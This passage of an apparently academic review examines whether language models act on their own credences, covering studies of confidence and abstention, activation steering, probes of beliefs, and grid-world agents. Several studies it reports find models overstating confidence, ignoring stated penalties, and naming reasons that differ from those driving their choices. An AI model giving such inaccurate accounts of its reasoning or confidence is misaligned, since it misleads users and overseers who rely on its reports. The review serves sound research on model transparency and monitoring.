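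Part of that difference may come from averaging, which cancels out the errors of individual models. In a comparison without averaging, a model's answers correlated 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. The answers therefore seemed to reflect something about how AI systems behave in general, but almost nothing specific to the model giving them. After accounting for how other models behaved, a model's predictions still had a small correlation of 0.12 with its behaviour, so they added some information that the other models' behaviour did not provide.

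A model's reports about itself may differ from its reports about a patient. It needs information about its own tendencies to predict how often it gives in to users, but it can estimate a patient's risk, and act on that estimate, without such information. Evidence on models' self-knowledge is mixed. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B learned to predict the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B itself did. But *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour reached 48.5% accuracy, while other models trained to predict the same behaviour levelled off at 35.2%.

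In the branching experiment, answers from the same passage predicted the decision better than answers from a different one, at least for Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. This is some evidence that the inferred credence depends on the particular run as well as on how risky the patient looked. But a second model that read the passage might predict the decision equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that an observer has to ask the original model.

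A model could be acting on its own credences even if another model's credences predicted its decisions perfectly. But an observer who had one model's credences would learn little from the other's, except in cases where the two disagreed. Those cases are also where Smolin and Wilder's data could best show whether a model's own credence guides its decisions.

All the decisions in the experiment are single choices with no later consequences. The Werewolf prompt tells the model to imagine the final vote of the game, so it has no reason to hide its suspicions or wait for more evidence. Earlier in the game, a player might avoid attention by voting against someone it trusted, and its credence would then be a worse guide to its vote. Smolin and Wilder leave tasks beyond single decisions to future work.

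### Stated reasons and inferred reasons

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, also compared what a model said with what they inferred from its choices, but they studied its reasons for choosing rather than its credences. Their models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The drugs, for example, were rated on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and neither drug was better on all four. The model had to give its choice and name the attribute that mattered most to that choice in a single line.

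The researchers used each model's choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave to each attribute. On 100 new problems, these weights predicted 80.4% of the choices of GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, averaged over settings with and without extended reasoning. A rule that weighted all attributes equally predicted 69.2%. The difference shows how much the fitted weights improve on predictions made from the ratings alone. Smolin and Wilder's results lack this kind of baseline.

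When explaining their choices, the models named the attribute with the greatest inferred influence only 61.0% of the time. Some mismatches occurred when two attributes had similar influence. In a related analysis, the mismatch rate was 42% for the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest in influence and 11% for the quarter where they were furthest apart. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, when the researchers included one.

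When the inferred attribute differed from the stated one, Freedman and Toni removed each from the prompt in turn to see which mattered more. Across 314 such cases, removing the inferred attribute changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the stated one. Some of these changes were probably random. In the main experiment, two answers to the same problem disagreed about 27% of the time when the researchers only repeated the question or changed the order of the options and attributes. If the rate was similar in these cases, removing the stated attribute had a modest effect beyond chance, and removing the inferred one had a much larger effect.

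## Confidence and the decision to answer, abstain or accept a task

Smolin and Wilder's experiments concerned credences about the outside world. A model's confidence is its credence that its own answer is right. It is relevant to the choice between answering and saying "I don't know", which comes up with almost any question.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points and abstaining earns nothing. If c is the model's confidence in its answer, answering has an expected score of c − (1 − c)λ. This is above zero when

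c > λ/(1 + λ).

If the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, is 0.1 points, the model should answer whenever its confidence exceeds about 9%, so even a blind guess among four options is worthwhile. The threshold is 50% when λ is 1 and about 99% when λ is 100. A model that is 90% confident should therefore answer under the first two penalties but abstain under the third, where answering has an expected score of −9.1.

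A model could follow only half of this rule, answering the questions on which it is most confident and skipping the rest, but requiring the same confidence however bad a mistake would be. Experiments give fairly good evidence that models choose which questions to answer by confidence, but the evidence that they adjust the threshold is much weaker.

### Predicting abstention from earlier confidence

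*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next 80B in four phases. The researchers turned SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, into a multiple-choice test with four options. In Phase 1 the models had to choose one, and the researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option's token. They used 1,000 other questions to rescale these probabilities to bring them closer to how often the models were right. The prompt didn't mention abstaining, so the confidence couldn't already reflect a decision to abstain.

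Phase 2 repeated the same 1,000 questions but added abstaining as a fifth option. The prompt urged caution and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

GPT-4o's confidence in Phase 1 helped predict which questions it would skip, but it left much of the variation unexplained. On the fitted curve, the model abstained 78% of the time at 30% confidence, 46% at 60% and 16% at 90%.

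The researchers also checked whether simpler facts about the questions predicted abstention as well as confidence did. They measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o got a question right over 20 runs with the options in different orders. They also scored how closely each question matched text retrieved from Wikipedia, and summarised each question's wording and topic in ten numbers. With all these predictors included, a rise of one standard deviation in confidence changed the log-odds of abstaining by 0.99, about ten times the effect of difficulty, the Wikipedia score or any of the ten numbers. The controls were incomplete, since the ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in the text representations they summarised.

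The results for Gemma bear on whether another model's credences would predict a model's decisions as well as its own do. Difficulty scores based on GPT-4o's record on the same questions predicted Gemma's abstentions with a pseudo-R² of 0.026, where 0 means no improvement over the average abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction. Adding Gemma's own confidence raised this to 0.084. Gemma's confidence therefore carried information about its abstentions that GPT-4o's record lacked, though even together the two predicted them poorly.

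The researchers also collected verbal reports separately after Phase 1. In all four models, verbal reports and token probabilities each improved the prediction when the other was already included. The two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4.

How confident GPT-4o had to be before it answered is less clear. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that it abstained half the time at a confidence of about 77%, but their coefficients for confidence alone imply about 56%. The discrepancy doesn't affect which questions GPT-4o was more likely to skip, but it does affect predictions at a confidence of 65%, where the first figure implies that GPT-4o would usually abstain and the second that it would usually answer.

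### Steering confidence up and down

Confidence might predict abstention only because both depend on the same features of a question. In Phase 3 the researchers therefore steered Gemma 3 27B, meaning they added a fixed pattern of numbers to its activations while it processed a prompt. They computed the pattern by subtracting the average activations for 25 low-confidence questions from the average for 25 high-confidence ones. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the pattern couldn't simply reflect the difference between right and wrong answers.

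They then applied the pattern to 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of them. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

The effect is large, but its cause is unclear because of how the researchers chose the 50 questions. They ranked questions by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. These probabilities averaged 0.64 and 0.12 in the high-confidence group, and 0.29 and 0.27 in the low-confidence group. The average margin differed by 0.50 between the groups, and 0.15 of that came from the probability of abstaining. The pattern may therefore partly represent an inclination to choose the fifth option. If so, adding or subtracting it could change how often Gemma abstained without changing any estimate of whether its answer was right.

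Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of steering's effect came from a shift in confidence and how much from a change in decision rule. They measured the shift in confidence as the rise in the probability of the best answer minus the rise in the probability of abstaining. They measured the change in decision rule as the change in how often Gemma abstained at a given probability of the best answer. The shift in confidence accounted for 67.1% of the effect and the change in decision rule for 26.2%. Allowing for difficulty raised the share from confidence to 71.0%.

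This analysis doesn't remove the problem, because the measured shift in confidence includes the probability of abstaining. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option was more probable than each of the other four. A large enough change in the margin is therefore a change in action.

For example, suppose the best answer has a probability of 0.40 and abstaining has 0.25. Steering raises the probability of abstaining to 0.50 without changing the relative probabilities of the four answers. Since the five probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer's falls to about 0.27. The mediation analysis would record a large loss of confidence, even though the model's comparison of the answers hadn't changed.

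A later experiment, in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), avoids this difficulty. Kumaran derived a steering pattern from Gemma 4 31B before any prompt had mentioned abstaining, by taking the difference between the model's activations after answers it rated with high verbal confidence and after those it rated with low. Kumaran also removed the part of this pattern that overlapped with a similar one for token probabilities. Steering towards low confidence still made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering.

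Together, the two experiments are fairly strong evidence that an internal state related to confidence affects whether a Gemma model answers. They test only one decision per question, and steering that works there may not control an agent's moves.

### When researchers state the threshold

In Phase 4, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, and its Phase 1 confidence still predicted which questions it would answer. The threshold and Phase 1 confidence had effects of about the same size.

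But GPT-4o didn't apply the thresholds exactly. When its Phase 1 confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any stated threshold below 80%. The fitted curve implies that, at that confidence, it abstained about 30% of the time at a threshold of 20%, half the time at 46% and 81% of the time at 90%. GPT-4o may have been more cautious than its instructions required, or the confidence that determined its choice may have been lower than the confidence the researchers measured.

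The models also differed in how they weighed confidence against the threshold. In a model that followed the instruction exactly, 10 extra points of confidence would offset a 10-point rise in the threshold. In practice, 10 extra points offset a rise of about 18 points for GPT-4o, 15 for Qwen, 10.5 for DeepSeek and 6.6 for Gemma.

Gemma's result also depended on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt used for the other models, it abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. Gemma can apparently respond to a threshold, but it may not respond to every prompt that states one clearly.

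### When models have to work out the threshold

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models only the scoring rule and left them to work out what it implied. A right answer earned 1 point, writing "ABSTAIN" earned nothing, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty, which the researchers varied from 0.1 to 100. They tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics).

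The models answered almost every question, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, so increased confidence doesn't explain why they kept answering. GPT-5 mini's stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam averaged 67% at high penalties. At that confidence, answering has an expected score of −2.6 points when a wrong answer loses 10 points and about −32 when it loses 100, while abstaining scores zero.

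The table gives results on Humanity's Last Exam for six of the models, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. "Agreement" is how often the model's decision to answer or abstain was the best one given its stated confidence. To make scores comparable across penalties, Wang and colleagues divided them by 1 + λ, so the worst possible score is close to −1.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Agreement | Actual score | Score if it had followed its stated confidence |
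|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 27% | −0.84 | −0.19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

All six models would have lost much less if they had applied the rule to their own stated confidence. They gave their confidence and their decision in the same reply, which should have made it easier for the two to agree. In a second version of the prompt, the researchers told the models to base the decision on their confidence and abstain if it was too low, but this made almost no difference.

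High agreement doesn't necessarily reflect good decisions, because a model can achieve it by always claiming to be certain. Gemini 2.5 Flash probably has the highest agreement in the table because its stated confidence was often high enough to justify answering, though its answers were mostly wrong. Low agreement can also result from inaccurate stated confidence. On grade-school mathematics at high penalties, GPT-5 nano stated an average confidence of 81%, and its decisions agreed with its stated confidence only 2% of the time. But it got nearly all the questions right and scored slightly better than it would have by following its stated confidence.

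### A good ranking with a fixed threshold

Wang and colleagues' results are compatible with confidence predicting well which questions a model skips. Suppose a model is given 100 questions, and its confidence is 5% on ten of them, 15% on another ten, and so on up to 95%. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 40%, whatever the penalty, it always skips the same 40 questions. Its confidence then predicts its abstentions with an AUROC of 1 at every penalty.

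The model's decisions are still poor at some penalties. When a wrong answer costs 0.1 points, it should skip only the ten questions where its confidence is 5%, but it skips 30 others. When a wrong answer costs 1 point, it should skip 50 and comes close. When a wrong answer costs 100 points, it should skip them all, but it answers 60 with an average confidence of 70%. Its expected score on those is −29.3 points per question.

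Anyone who had watched this model under one penalty could predict its choices under the others, but only by ignoring the scoring rule.

### Rewards for abstaining

Wang and colleagues attribute the constant answering to a deep tendency to respond that simple changes to the prompt can't easily override. Other experiments suggest that the prompt's wording matters more than this implies. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, one of the models in the table, on PopQA, a question set that emphasises obscure facts. The model answered 97% of the questions under a plain prompt, but only 29% when the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

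Zong and colleagues wrote their own prompt, in which they asked for a confidence level, listed five principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and explained the scoring. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned 0.4. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions. The researchers also tested the prompt's components separately and concluded that the number of points for abstaining had the strongest influence on when models answered.

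If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining earns g points, the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds (λ + g)/(1 + λ). Under Zong and colleagues' scoring rule, this threshold is 70%. A rule that deducts about 2.3 points for a wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining has the same threshold, so a model that maximised its expected score would make the same choices under both. If models respond to a reward for abstaining but ignore an equivalent penalty for mistakes, they are reacting to how the prompt describes the options rather than calculating which option has the higher expected score.

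The two studies used different questions and prompts, so they can't establish this. Researchers could test it by giving the same model the same questions under both scoring rules.

### Confidence as a sign of commitment

Even if confidence predicts whether a model will stand by an answer, it may not be an estimate of whether the answer is right. Kumaran tested this by asking eight models to answer a question and, in a separate step, state their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it by showing it to a fictitious user or to abstain. The models included GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and four reasoning models, among them Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.

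Kumaran found that verbal confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC that was on average 0.16 higher across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and type of report. The AUROC of token probabilities did not differ reliably between the two. Verbal confidence was still an imperfect guide to the decision, because its AUROC for correctness was often not far above chance and the increase of 0.16 was measured from there.

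This kind of gap can also occur when verbal confidence is an honest and accurate estimate of correctness. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in half its answers and 80% in the other half, and is right at exactly those rates. If it commits only to the 80% answers, its confidence predicts its decisions with an AUROC of 1 but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.62, because many of the 60% answers are right and some of the 80% answers are wrong.

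Kumaran therefore removed the part of the verbal reports that token probabilities could explain. In the four models that didn't reason before answering, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness only at about chance, with a median of 0.49. Verbal confidence in these models evidently contains something that affects or reflects the decision to answer but doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

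Kumaran found that excess confidence predicted decisions but not accuracy, and interprets it as readiness to commit. It could also be a mistaken belief. A model that overestimates its knowledge of sport, for example, would state high confidence in its answers about sport and commit to them because it believes they are right, which would produce the same result. Kumaran acknowledges that a subjective estimate needn't match the truth to count as confidence.

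A probe on activations recorded just after Gemma 4 answered, before it had seen any prompt about abstaining, predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. Another probe predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. These results don't distinguish readiness to commit to the answer from a strong but unreliable belief that it was right.

Raising the penalty for a mistake could separate the two explanations, because it should lower a model's readiness to commit but not its belief that the answer is right. Wang and colleagues found that stated confidence stayed the same as penalties rose, as a belief should. But their models also kept answering, so their readiness to commit may not have changed either. The test requires a model that abstains more when penalties rise.

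Under either explanation, a model's verbal confidence may be a better guide to whether it will stick to an answer than to whether a user should trust that answer.

### Accepting tasks that may fail

A model can also estimate its chance of success before it starts a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts to write Python code. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and chose whether to accept. If it accepted, it earned $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it didn't, so it should have accepted whenever its estimate was above 50%. Barkan and colleagues selected the tasks so that each model could do about half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that predicted its successes perfectly would earn $0.50 per contract offered.

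All the models overestimated their chances of success, even after repeated failures, but their decisions largely followed their estimates. When Barkan and colleagues fitted a utility function to each model's choices, the choices were consistent with maximising expected utility given the probabilities the model had stated. Most of the poor decisions therefore came from overconfident estimates rather than from a failure to act on them.

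By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned to accept only about half of those offered, and its profits rose. Its ability to tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones didn't improve, and its average estimate of its chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues take this as a sign of risk aversion. For example, if a cautious model accepts only contracts it rates above 75% and most of its estimates are near 80%, a fall of ten points would make it decline most contracts. The model might instead have raised its threshold after losing money. Comparing early and late decisions at the same stated probability would show which happened.

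GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profits stayed near zero.

The stakes explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and Wang and colleagues' finding that models don't act on their confidence. A $1 gain against a $1 loss corresponds to a penalty of 1, and Wang and colleagues also found high agreement between confidence and decisions at penalties of 5 or less. An overconfident model's estimates are usually above 50%, so at these stakes they usually favor accepting. Because the stakes never changed, the experiment didn't test whether the models would require more confidence when failure cost more. The models also gave their estimates and decisions in the same conversation, which may have increased the agreement between them. Barkan and colleagues switched off extended reasoning to get forecasts before the models had solved the task, so models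 that can reason first may choose differently.

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new forecast after every step of a software-repair task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and their confidence slowly rose on tasks they eventually failed. Barkan and colleagues did not collect decisions about whether to continue, so the experiment does not show whether rising confidence keeps an agent working on a task it should abandon.

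## Beliefs read from activations and the actions that follow

Researchers can use a probe to read what a model represents about its surroundings, such as where it is on a map, without relying on the model's verbal reports. But the information a probe finds may not affect what the model does.

### What a successful probe shows

Researchers train a probe on prompts that they have labelled with the fact they want to read, such as whether a door in a maze is open. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each number in the activations a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

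Pr(open) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The researchers adjust w and b until the probabilities fit the labels, then test the probe on new prompts. The model itself doesn't change.

A probe can score well by learning the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word an arbitrary label, which a probe could learn only by memorising words. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate at identifying parts of speech and 71.2% accurate on the arbitrary labels. The 26-point difference is better evidence of what the activations encode than the 97.2% accuracy alone.

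The fact being probed for is often in the prompt, and *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a flexible enough probe can recover anything that can be computed from the input. The paper adds that a probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is missing, since it may be present in another form or elsewhere in the network.

Other experiments found information that a probe could read but the model didn't seem to use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could reliably recover linguistic properties from models that couldn't have used those properties for their task. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that probes could read many facts about Sudoku puzzles and mazes from networks that solve them, but removing the patterns that the probes relied on had little effect on performance, or about as much effect as removing random patterns.

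### Editing a board position

The best-known evidence that a model can use the information a probe reads from its activations comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal next moves from lists of earlier moves. The network never saw a board, but probes could recover the positions of the pieces from its activations. The researchers then changed the activations so that the probes decoded a different board. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one.

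At first, linear probes did worse than more flexible ones. Neel Nanda and colleagues explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network represented each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent, but the earlier probes had been trained to classify pieces as black or white. Linear probes worked once the labels matched the network's representation, and simple edits to the activations controlled the moves. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, obtained similar results by editing the board representation of a model trained on real chess games.

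These representations come close to meeting the use criterion for the one task the networks had. A general language model has many tasks, and a probe may combine information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B when the model was instructed to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler features, and ranked the features both by how closely they matched the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

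Removing the features that ranked highly on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The features that mattered only to the probe had the largest effect on the probe's reading, so a truth probe's reading can change a lot when the model's behaviour hardly does. As in Marks and Tegmark's experiment, the behaviour measured was a true-or-false answer rather than an action.

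### An agent looking for a key

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested whether probe readings agree with an agent's moves. Their agent, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. At each step, the prompt showed the entire grid, including the agent's position, and whether the agent had the key. The model reasoned about what to do, then moved left, right, up or down. The researchers collected 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts. They also made the model choose a move before reasoning, to compare the two choices.

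The agent could be in 142 states, each a combination of its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Okcu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of these three facts and multiplied the results to get a probability for every state. They did this with activations from the last three tokens of the prompt, and again with those from the last three tokens of the reasoning. In both cases they trained the probes on 80% of the states and tested them on the rest.

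The researchers inferred the model's preferences from its moves using inverse reinforcement learning, which assigns higher values to the states the model tends to move to. They assumed that the model chooses each move with a probability given by a softmax over the values of the states its possible moves lead to. They fitted one set of values to the moves the model made without reasoning and another to the moves it made after reasoning.

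The belief-action gap combines the two estimates. If the model makes move a, the gap is

R = maxₐ′ E[g(s, a′)] − E[g(s, a)],

where g(s, a) is the inferred value of the state that move a leads to from state s, and E is the average over the probe's probabilities for s. The gap is the expected value that the model gave up by not making the best move under its measured belief and inferred preferences.

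Suppose the probe assigns a 70% probability to the agent being in cell A and 30% to it being in cell B. From A, moving right leads to a cell worth 5 and moving up leads to one worth 3. From B, moving right runs into a wall and leaves the agent in a cell worth 1, while moving up leads to a cell worth 4. The expected value is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 for moving right and 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3 for moving up. The gap is therefore 0.5 if the agent moves up and zero if it moves right.

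The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, while the probes became less accurate. On new states, the position probe picked the right cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. It came within one cell 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after it. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with the information it had, and that this didn't come from a more precise estimate of its state.

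### How much of the gap is measurement error

A less certain reading can reduce the gap even if the model's behaviour doesn't change. In the example, if the probe had put the agent in cell A with a probability of 95% instead of 70%, moving right would have had an expected value of 4.8 and moving up 3.05. Moving up would then have produced a gap of 1.75 instead of 0.5, even with the same preferences and the same move.

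Okcu and colleagues also calculated the value of perfect information, which is how much the agent could expect to gain by learning its state before it moved. In the example, this value rises from 0.15 to 0.90 as the probe's certainty falls from 95% to 70%. Adding it to the gap gives the expected loss compared with an agent that always knew its state. The table shows the averages for all decisions and for decisions in states that the probes hadn't trained on.

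| Measure | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after reasoning | New states, before reasoning | New states, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Expected loss (sum) | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |

On new states, the gap fell by 0.117 but the expected loss fell by only 0.030. This is what one would expect if much of the fall in the gap came from vaguer probe readings. Since the prompt shows the agent's true state, the researchers could check this by calculating the loss at that state, which wouldn't depend on the probes.

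The vaguer readings probably mean that the position was harder to decode, not that the model had lost track of it. The researchers trained the probes on the true state, so a reading of 35% for a cell reflects how well the probe can find the position in the activations, and the model itself may have been certain of it. An earlier study of the same model, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), suggests why decoding got harder. It also found that maps decoded from gpt-oss-20b got worse after reasoning, while accuracy at decoding the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The last few tokens before a move may mostly represent the move, and the model can still look up its position in the prompt.

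The model's verbal reports support this explanation. Okcu and colleagues asked the model in separate queries about its surroundings, for example whether there was a wall to its left. In 15 states where they compared its answers with the probes, the answers were right about every wall, while the probes' accuracy ranged from 73.3% to 100% depending on the direction.

Training a probe on probabilities instead of facts can keep researchers from confusing the probe's uncertainty with the model's. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave language models sequences of symbols from processes with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a sequence can calculate how likely each hidden state is. Linear probes recovered those probabilities from the models' activations much better than they recovered shuffled or random ones. A probe reading of 35% for a hidden state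 can therefore reflect evidence that leaves the state uncertain. The experiment didn't test whether the models acted on those probabilities.

The inferred preferences are another source of error. They predicted 29.2% of the model's moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Before reasoning, the model chose some moves much more often than others, so always guessing its most common move might have worked as well as using the fitted values. Errors in these values can create an apparent gap between beliefs and actions where none exists. If the cell above A were really worth 4 to the agent instead of 3, moving up would have an expected value of 4.0 and be the best move in the original example.

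Even with perfect measurements, the gap wouldn't be zero, because softmax choice is partly random. Suppose an agent knows its position and values one move at 1 more than each of the other three. Under the rule that Okcu and colleagues assumed, it makes the best move 48% of the time, so its average gap is about 0.52, which is larger than either of the averages they measured. A gap would show that a model fails to act on its beliefs only if it exceeded the gap predicted by the fitted choice rule. The values before and after reasoning also come from separate fits, so their units may not be equivalent.

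The fully visible grid also limits the result because it gave the agent little reason to be wrong about its position. A belief measure is most useful when the belief is wrong, because knowing the facts is then not enough to predict what the agent will do. Arghal and colleagues found that 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the map decoded from its activations, but about 87% were optimal on the real one. Overall, the decoded belief predicted the moves less well than the facts did.

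Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, which could mean that the model was acting on a mistaken belief. But any inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right. A comparison with maps that had similar errors at random would show how much of the 57.9% is due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues chose a visible grid partly because models performed badly when part of it was hidden. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced its steps needlessly and moved towards known dead ends. Such behaviour would make it hard to tell whether a bad move resulted from a false belief or poor planning.

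### Belief reports as a warning of bad moves

Okcu and colleagues also tested whether they could predict a bad decision from the model's verbal reports. They interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move, to track how its preferred move changed. The preference typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. For 46 decisions, they also asked the model at each point whether there were walls around the agent, whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open.

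The researchers looked at 5,283 points where the preferred move was optimal. In 347 of them (6.6%), the model switched to a worse move within the next three sentences. The researchers tried to predict these switches and scored their predictions by AUPRC, which is roughly the average share of warnings that are correct as the threshold for issuing them is lowered. Random warnings would score 0.066.

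Without the reports, a predictor scored 0.273 using how far the reasoning had progressed, how strongly the model preferred its current move, and how much its preferences had just changed. Adding the reports raised the score to 0.334, an improvement of 0.061 (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.123). When the researchers tried to predict a switch in the next sentence, the result was inconclusive.

This is a test of incremental validity, and adding the reports improved prediction by a modest and uncertain margin. But the first predictor didn't include the agent's position. Answers about nearby walls partly reveal that position, and some parts of the grid may be harder to get through than others. If that explains the improvement, the reports wouldn't help an observer who could see the grid.

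The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with at least one of the six reports going from right to wrong or back. In 66 of the 161 switches from an optimal move to a worse one, all six reports stayed correct. Because the reports' correctness so rarely changed, most of the switches to a worse move didn't come from a new error about the agent's immediate surroundings. The model may instead have been wrong about something the researchers didn't ask about, such as the length of a route, or it may have planned badly.

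### Editing the text and editing the activations

To find out what controls the model's moves, Okcu and colleagues took part of its reasoning from one decision and placed it after the prompt from another, in which the model had made a different move. The model then gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move from the decision that supplied the prompt.

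Adding a single sentence could also change the model's move. When the sentence said that the model's second choice was the correct move, the model always switched to it if its probability for the move it would eventually have made was below 0.7. It still switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed its choice in 9.6% of cases.

Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning, where a probe could read how settled the model's choice was. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, as often as adding a random pattern did. Replacing all the activations for those tokens at one layer with activations from another decision produced the other decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases.

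This contrast is weak evidence about whether beliefs drive the model's moves, because neither kind of edit targeted a belief on its own. The added sentence named a move, and a model might follow it without changing what it believes about the grid. The probe at the edited location measured how settled the choice was, so its success was no particular reason to expect edits there to change which move the model made.

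The text edits also had an advantage because an added sentence stays in the context, where the model can use it at every layer. The activation edits covered only 12 tokens of reasoning that was typically about 1,500 tokens long, and the rest still supported the original move. Arghal and colleagues had already found that edits at a single layer didn't work on this model. They replaced activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations at all layers at once, and only at the tokens of the grid itself or just before the move. Replacing the grid's activations at every layer is almost the same as showing the model a different grid.

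Editing activations has changed behavior in other models. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool, before the models had written any reasoning. Steering the same activations changed some of the decisions. Steering confidence also changed how often Gemma abstained, as described in the previous section. The tool-call probes were accurate because they detected the decision directly. Such a probe is useful to an observer, but it doesn't measure what the model believed when it decided.

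### Amplifying one of two answers

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a more consistent effect from editing activations, but uses a looser definition of belief. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions with two competing answers. For example, one prompt claimed that Fiat made the Infiniti QX, a Nissan car, and asked who made it. They treated the model's internal representations of "Nissan" and "Fiat" as competing beliefs, and its final answer as the action.

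To measure how dominant a belief is, they take the activations from a point in the model's reasoning and insert them into a separate prompt, in place of the "x" in a sentence that begins to tell the user about x. If the model then writes about Fiat, that point counts towards Fiat. The dominance of a belief is the share of points that count towards it. This measure doesn't require a trained probe or labels for what is true.

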